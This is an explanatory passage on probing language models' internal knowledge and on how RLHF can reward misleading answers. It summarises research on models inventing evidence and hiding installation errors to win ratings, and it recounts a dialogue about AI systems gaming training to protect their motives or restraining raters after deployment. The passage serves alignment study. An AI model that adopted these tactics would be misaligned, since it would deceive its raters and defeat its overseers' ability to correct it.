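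Part of such a gap may come from how the model turns its probabilities into an answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" to all 1,200. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also largely separated them, without a probe.

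| Size of the Qwen3 model | Correct written answers | AUC of "yes" score minus "no" score | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model was so biased towards "yes" that it gave that answer regardless of its evidence. Changing a single number, the threshold between "yes" and "no", raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's, mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". In these two larger models, the probe added about 0.01 to what the scores already showed.

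If the koala network gives the toy a lower probability of being a koala than it gives real koalas, a developer could correct some of its answers by choosing a better threshold. If it gives both the same probability, only access to its internal activity could help.

A threshold can't explain every gap, though. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested models on negated statements about where cities are. In the pretrained versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly. OLMo 2's answers made little use of the distinction, and Apertus's tended to rank false statements above true ones, which no change of threshold would fix. A probe trained on statements without "not" also ranked the negated ones backwards. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation.

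Ordinary fine-tuning to make the models useful as assistants made their answers much more accurate. Laubrock measured accuracy by sensitivity, which is zero at chance and 4.54 for a perfect score in this test. Apertus rose from −0.88 to 4.54 and OLMo 2 from 0.80 to 3.36, while the probes were perfect before and after. But this kind of training generally made models worse at answering whether a person or an AI had written a text, although probes could still tell the texts apart.

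Laubrock concludes that the training mainly changed how the model uses what it represents to answer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) likewise found that models represent truth very similarly before and after such training, and that a probe trained on one version worked almost as well on the other. But in OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the model represents negated statements. Copying the fine-tuned model's internal activity for the statement into the pretrained model, at one middle layer, transferred 82% of the repair.

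Nobody trained these models on systematically wrong labels for the test questions, so the experiments with false answers test more directly whether a model keeps accurate knowledge that its output doesn't use.

### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activity it reads contains information about the truth, but not that the model uses that information. Mallen and colleagues tested whether the model uses it by flipping the model's activity along the direction each probe had found. Directions based on the average difference between true and false examples changed the answers far more than directions from ordinary logistic regression. The effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where probes were most reliable, and the flip may simply have disrupted later processing.

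The information may also come from the question rather than from anything the model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes predicting one model's mistakes from another model's internal activity on the same questions. If that works as well as using the first model's own activity, the first model's probe may be detecting only which questions are hard. Villuri and colleagues found a related problem in their logic test, where a probe given the conclusion without its premises still had an AUC of 0.817 because many false conclusions sounded implausible on their own.

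Shared human misconceptions could be even harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model gives a wrong answer because of a strong association, it uses nearly the same internal process as when it recalls a fact. The paper concludes that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is correct. If the pretraining text often called the toy a koala, the model's internal activity might look like ordinary recall.

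A failed probe is also ambiguous. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) points out that when an internal signal of falsehood weakens after fine-tuning, the model may have stopped treating the statement as false, or the signal may have moved to where the original probe can't detect it. Refitting the probe to each fine-tuned model helps to distinguish these possibilities, and one of the study's main results held after the researchers did so.

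The probe's own labels are also a problem, because they usually come from people. If those people also call the toy a koala, the probe may learn to do the same, even if the network distinguishes toys from animals perfectly. Leaving out the doubtful photographs wouldn't help, because "koala" and "what the labellers call a koala" would then coincide again. Similarly, the truth and the model's answer usually coincided in Alice's prompts, and which one Mallen and colleagues' probes found depended partly on the layer.

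An early attempt to do without labels was contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. The method turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It then searches the model's internal activity for a direction that gives the two statements opposite truth values. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to the "yes" and "no" statements, the loss for each pair is

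[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second penalises the probe for giving both statements a probability of one half, which would satisfy the first term but give no information about the answer. Before the search, the method removes the average difference between the "yes" and "no" statements so that the probe can't just detect which word is present.

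Like the search for consistent labels, this search doesn't single out the truth. If p⁺ is 1 whenever the labellers would say "yes" and 0 otherwise, and p⁻ is the reverse, the loss is zero even where the labellers are wrong. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that after the method removes the difference between "yes" and "no", the most prominent feature left may not be the knowledge the researchers want.

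Mallen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it on Alice's easy ones. Because the method needs almost no labels, they could also train it on all the data, including Bob's hard questions. It then recovered only 15%, even though they used correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

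## When human ratings are used as a reward

People who help to train chatbots often rate answers that the chatbot itself wrote, whereas a koala labeller judges photographs that someone else took. Training then makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a reward model to predict them and use it for most of the rating.

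A rare labelling mistake stays rare in a fixed set of photographs, but when a model is rewarded for high ratings of its own answers, it learns to give more of the kinds of answers raters overrate.

### Rare mistakes among many candidates

Suppose a model writes n answers to a question and developers keep the one with the highest rating. The raters judge 99% of possible answers correctly but rate the other 1% above every good answer, perhaps because those answers cite impressive sources that don't exist. The developers then keep an overrated answer whenever the model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

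| Number of candidates | Chance that the top-rated answer is an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

The raters are equally accurate in every row. Rating the winning answer again would probably catch a random mistake, but not a bias the raters share, such as trusting answers with many citations.

Eli Tyre made a similar distinction in his 2023 dialogue with Wentworth, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. When people rate a system's own outputs, he argued, they discourage the misrepresentations they catch and reward the ones they miss. Over time, this could turn accidental misrepresentation into skilled deception. He first thought developers could avoid the problem by having people score a fixed set of outcomes described in fiction or news reports. But developers would then train a reward model on those scores, and the AI would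 learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead.

Wentworth replied that a reward model can be slightly wrong everywhere without doing much harm. Tyre wasn't sure. When he tried at 20 to read more pages a day, he drifted towards lighter books, and this seemed to him to happen because page count was an imprecise measure, not because it failed in unfamiliar conditions. But he agreed that the worst cases are those where the measure is wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome. The raters in the example are such a case, because they are completely wrong about 1% of answers even though their average error is small.

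Wentworth thought human ratings are often far off. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity don't match what they remember later or what they predicted beforehand. He said queues might take up 95% of his day at a theme park but only 30% of his memory of it. An AI rewarded for visitors' ratings given the next day would have little reason to shorten the queues.

### Aiming at happiness or at the rating

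Tyre proposed giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and good films, along with unhappy ones that look similar. He didn't think the AI would need a precise definition of happiness, because so many examples might rule out every misunderstanding that matters. He wouldn't mind if the AI decided that happy people could be computer simulations, but he would be horrified if it created beings that acted as if they were having fun and felt nothing.

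Wentworth thought the AI would form a concept of happiness even without labels, but would still aim at high ratings. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 training situations, the action that makes people happiest also gets the highest rating, and in the other five a different action gets it. A system that aims at happiness gets the top rating 95 times, while one that aims at the rating gets it all 100 times, so training favours the second system, although both may understand happiness equally well. Wentworth thought things might turn out all right if someone managed to aim an AI at the concept of happiness itself.

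The two aims could diverge much further after training, when the system has more power to act. If its concept of the rating process is "a person looks at a few snapshots and gives a thumbs up", it could perfect whatever appears in the snapshots and neglect everything else. If the concept refers to the actual raters, it could lock them into suits that press the thumbs-up button.

Tyre objected that raters would severely penalise anything like restraining them, for example if the system tried it in a simulation. Wentworth replied that a system with an accurate model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation. Restraining simulated raters would earn a bad rating from the real ones, while restraining the real ones would guarantee good ratings. The same reasoning would therefore lead the system to leave raters alone in training and restrain them afterwards, without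 any long-term plan to deceive. This answers Tyre's objection only for a system that already models its training in that much detail.

Tyre still expected simpler motives to form earlier. A system penalised for stabbing and shooting people might learn that violating anyone's bodily autonomy is bad. If it generalised too little, it might avoid stabbing people with pine-handled knives but not birch-handled ones. If it generalised too far, it would treat every penalty as evidence about what raters dislike and lose the protection of the simpler motive. So training could end too early, with motives too narrow to cover new situations, or too late, after the system has learned to aim at the ratings.

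He also described a scenario he called bizarre. A system that had come to care about people early on might later work out how the raters err, and give them the answers they wanted so that training wouldn't change its motives. Tyre doubted Wentworth's claim that a generally intelligent system would rely mostly on planning. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was fairly general but seemed to him to rely more on overlapping rules of thumb. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question.

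### Staying close to the pretrained model

An early example of a system exploiting its raters is a simulated robot hand from 2017. People watched videos of the hand and judged how well it was grasping a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, and some raters believed it was holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this example to introduce the problem.

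In an online exchange with Wentworth in 2024, the writer Zack Davis argued that this example is weak evidence about language models. The robot hand had learned everything from ratings, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and RLHF only adjusts it afterwards. To keep the adjusted model close to the pretrained one, developers also subtract a penalty from the reward, and this penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. Davis expected some flattery from such a model, but not bribes or threats, which he thought would be a large departure from what it wrote before RLHF.

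Wentworth replied in the voice of a pessimistic character Davis had invented, and warned that he wouldn't necessarily say all of it himself. His main points were that nobody had derived anything about safety from a small divergence, and that training on human writing should make it easier for a model to predict what fools people.

A short calculation supports both of them. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer and β the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that earn the highest reward after the penalty are

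π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose all ordinary answers earn the same reward and one kind of bad answer earns one point more. The table compares two cases. In the first, the bad answers cite invented sources, which the pretrained model does in 1% of its answers. In the second, they offer the rater a bribe, which the pretrained model does in one answer in a million.

| Strength of the penalty, β | Answers with invented sources | Answers with a bribe |
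|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |

At a strength of 0.2, the penalty almost completely prevents bribes, as Davis expected, but most answers now contain invented sources. Staying close to the pretrained model protects raters from behaviour that was very unlikely to begin with, but helps much less against a persuasive mistake that the model already makes sometimes. The one-in-a-million figure may also be too low for bribes, since the web contains plenty of text in which people threaten each other or make promises.

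Davis wondered why GPT-4 didn't bribe or threaten its raters, since it could list bribery as a strategy when he asked. Wentworth answered that bribes and threats don't work well. He recalled a Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. Only two people succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He therefore expected models to exploit raters through popular falsehoods, citations nobody checks and advice whose harms appear only years later. He thought developers would be slow to fix such problems because they wouldn't notice them.

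Davis's evidence came from an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained language models to write summaries and varied the strength of the penalty. As the penalty became weaker, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. When predicted ratings keep improving while real ones get worse, it is called reward over-optimisation. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries were full of triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the reward model apparently scored highly.

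Davis found the result encouraging because a moderate penalty worked and the researchers could see when it was too weak. Wentworth objected that the experiment used human preferences as its standard, so it could show where the reward model mispredicted those preferences but not where people had misjudged the summaries.

Davis also questioned whether training on ratings produces a system that seeks high ratings. RLHF makes behaviour more common if it earned reward in the past, but the resulting system need not pursue reward for its own sake. He compared this to his own refusal to take heroin, which he avoids because he knows it would reinforce its own use. But the calculation with invented sources doesn't depend on what the system seeks, because the overrated answers earn more reward and so become more common either way.

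### More convincing but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to measure correctness separately from approval. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

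The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One predicted people's judgements of similar arguments. The other, called "general", predicted which of two chatbot replies users of a public website would prefer. The researchers had too few human ratings for programming, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

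New evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer to judge the question responses. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed, but the evaluators approved more outputs and made more mistakes. The table shows how much approval rose, along with correctness and evaluator error before and after training.

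| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They seemed to be trying at least as hard as before, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote more varied tests. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but its evaluator still judged it correct.

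The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more correct, and its wrong answers misled people much less often. They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe of the model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance, although the same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code.

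Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs may explain much of them. They say the bugs kept the question-answering model from learning to be right, so it is unsurprising that it learned to be persuasive. On the programming task, the code also cut off about 35% of the prompts, which contain the problem and its tests.

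Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, the one with general preferences. With a newer model and small changes to make the set-up more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the model still learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed and training appeared to make the model much more accurate. Wen has defended the original set-up as realistic. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

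The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the result depends partly on which way of getting a higher rating is easier to learn. The same reward can improve accuracy if the model can find the right answer and raters tend to recognise it, but a model that can't find the right answer can only raise its rating by being more persuasive. If that is right, the risk should be greatest on questions where raters can't tell a right answer from a plausible one, because a right answer then gets no higher rating.

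### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also make mistakes because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where an AI knows everything about its situation but the rater sees only some of it. (Leon Lang, who led this work, is not the Lang who led the earlier work on film reviews.) In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and bases the rating on it, but the training method treats the rating as though the rater had seen everything.

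In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log afterwards. The assistant can run the installation with a setting that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

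| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding the errors. It would stop doing so only if the rater thought that more than 80% of empty logs meant a hidden failure.

The general result follows from a simple sum. Let O be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what the assistant has done, and U the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. For any way of behaving,

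apparent value = true value + O − U

Hiding errors has a true value of 0.5, an O of 2 and a U of 0, so its apparent value is 2.5. If the behaviour that looks best differs from the one that is best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so it must have a larger O or a smaller U. Lang and colleagues call a larger O deceptive inflation and a smaller U overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, but it doesn't require the AI to intend anything.

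Overjustification is wasteful rather than misleading. If a successful installation does not appear in the log, a sceptical rater may assume that nothing happened. The assistant then learns to print pages of unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

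Developers could try to correct for this by working out what the raters believed. In four simulated cases where the researchers knew the raters' beliefs exactly, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those to luck.

The failure shows why knowing the raters' beliefs may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages. The ratings therefore depend only on the average value that the rater places on the two cases, and the same ratings could come from a rater who hates having errors hidden or from one who loves it.

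### Working out values from beliefs

Lang and Forré develop this idea for raters who think in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". If a rater rates the robot hand highly because it seems to be holding the ball, developers who know this can reward actual grasping instead of the hand's position in front of the camera.

In their theory, the value of what happened is a weighted sum of its features, and the rating is the same sum with the features the rater believes were present:

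true value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

rating = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Here λ is how strongly each feature was actually present, ε is how strongly the rater believes it was present, and R is how much the rater values it. With enough ratings, developers who know every λ and ε can solve for R and then calculate the true value.

Suppose a rater gives 5 points to a program that seems valid but contains a security flaw the rater has missed. If the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater dislikes flaws. A rater who wanted flawed programs could have given the same ratings. Now suppose the rater notices the flaw in another, otherwise identical program and gives it −5. Validity must be worth 5 points and a flaw −10, so the first program is really worth −5. The developers can correct the first rating even if the rater never discovers the mistake.

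More generally, Lang and Forré prove that developers can recover the rater's values if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater sometimes believes are present. Raters can still make many mistakes, but if something bad can happen, they must recognise it at least some of the time. The koala labellers don't meet this condition if they never recognise any toy as a toy. Even someone who knew exactly what the labellers believed couldn't then work out from their labels what they would want a model to say about toys.

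Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, or of what the person believes about each. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large pretrained model in place of both. One version of the model would examine everything that happened, and a second would imitate the rater's understanding. Developers might create the second version by showing the model only what the rater saw, by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a less capable copy from earlier in training. They would fit weights that predict the ratings from the second version's activity, then apply those weights to the first version's activity.

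This proposal deliberately uses a human simulator. One version of the model reproduces the raters' mistaken beliefs so that the other can apply the raters' values to what really happened. For this to work, the version simulating the raters must miss what people miss, not just answer as they would. A model prompted to think like a human evaluator might still represent the security flaw internally, and the weights would then treat a flaw the rater missed as one the rater had seen and approved of. Lang and Forré call their ideas preliminary and haven't tested them.

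Tyre asked Wentworth about a more direct remedy, in which raters could find out everything the AI knows before giving a rating. Wentworth thought this might be enough to make the ratings safe, but saw little point in training on them if raters had that ability. He said that anyone with such access to a system's knowledge should use it to set the system's goals directly.
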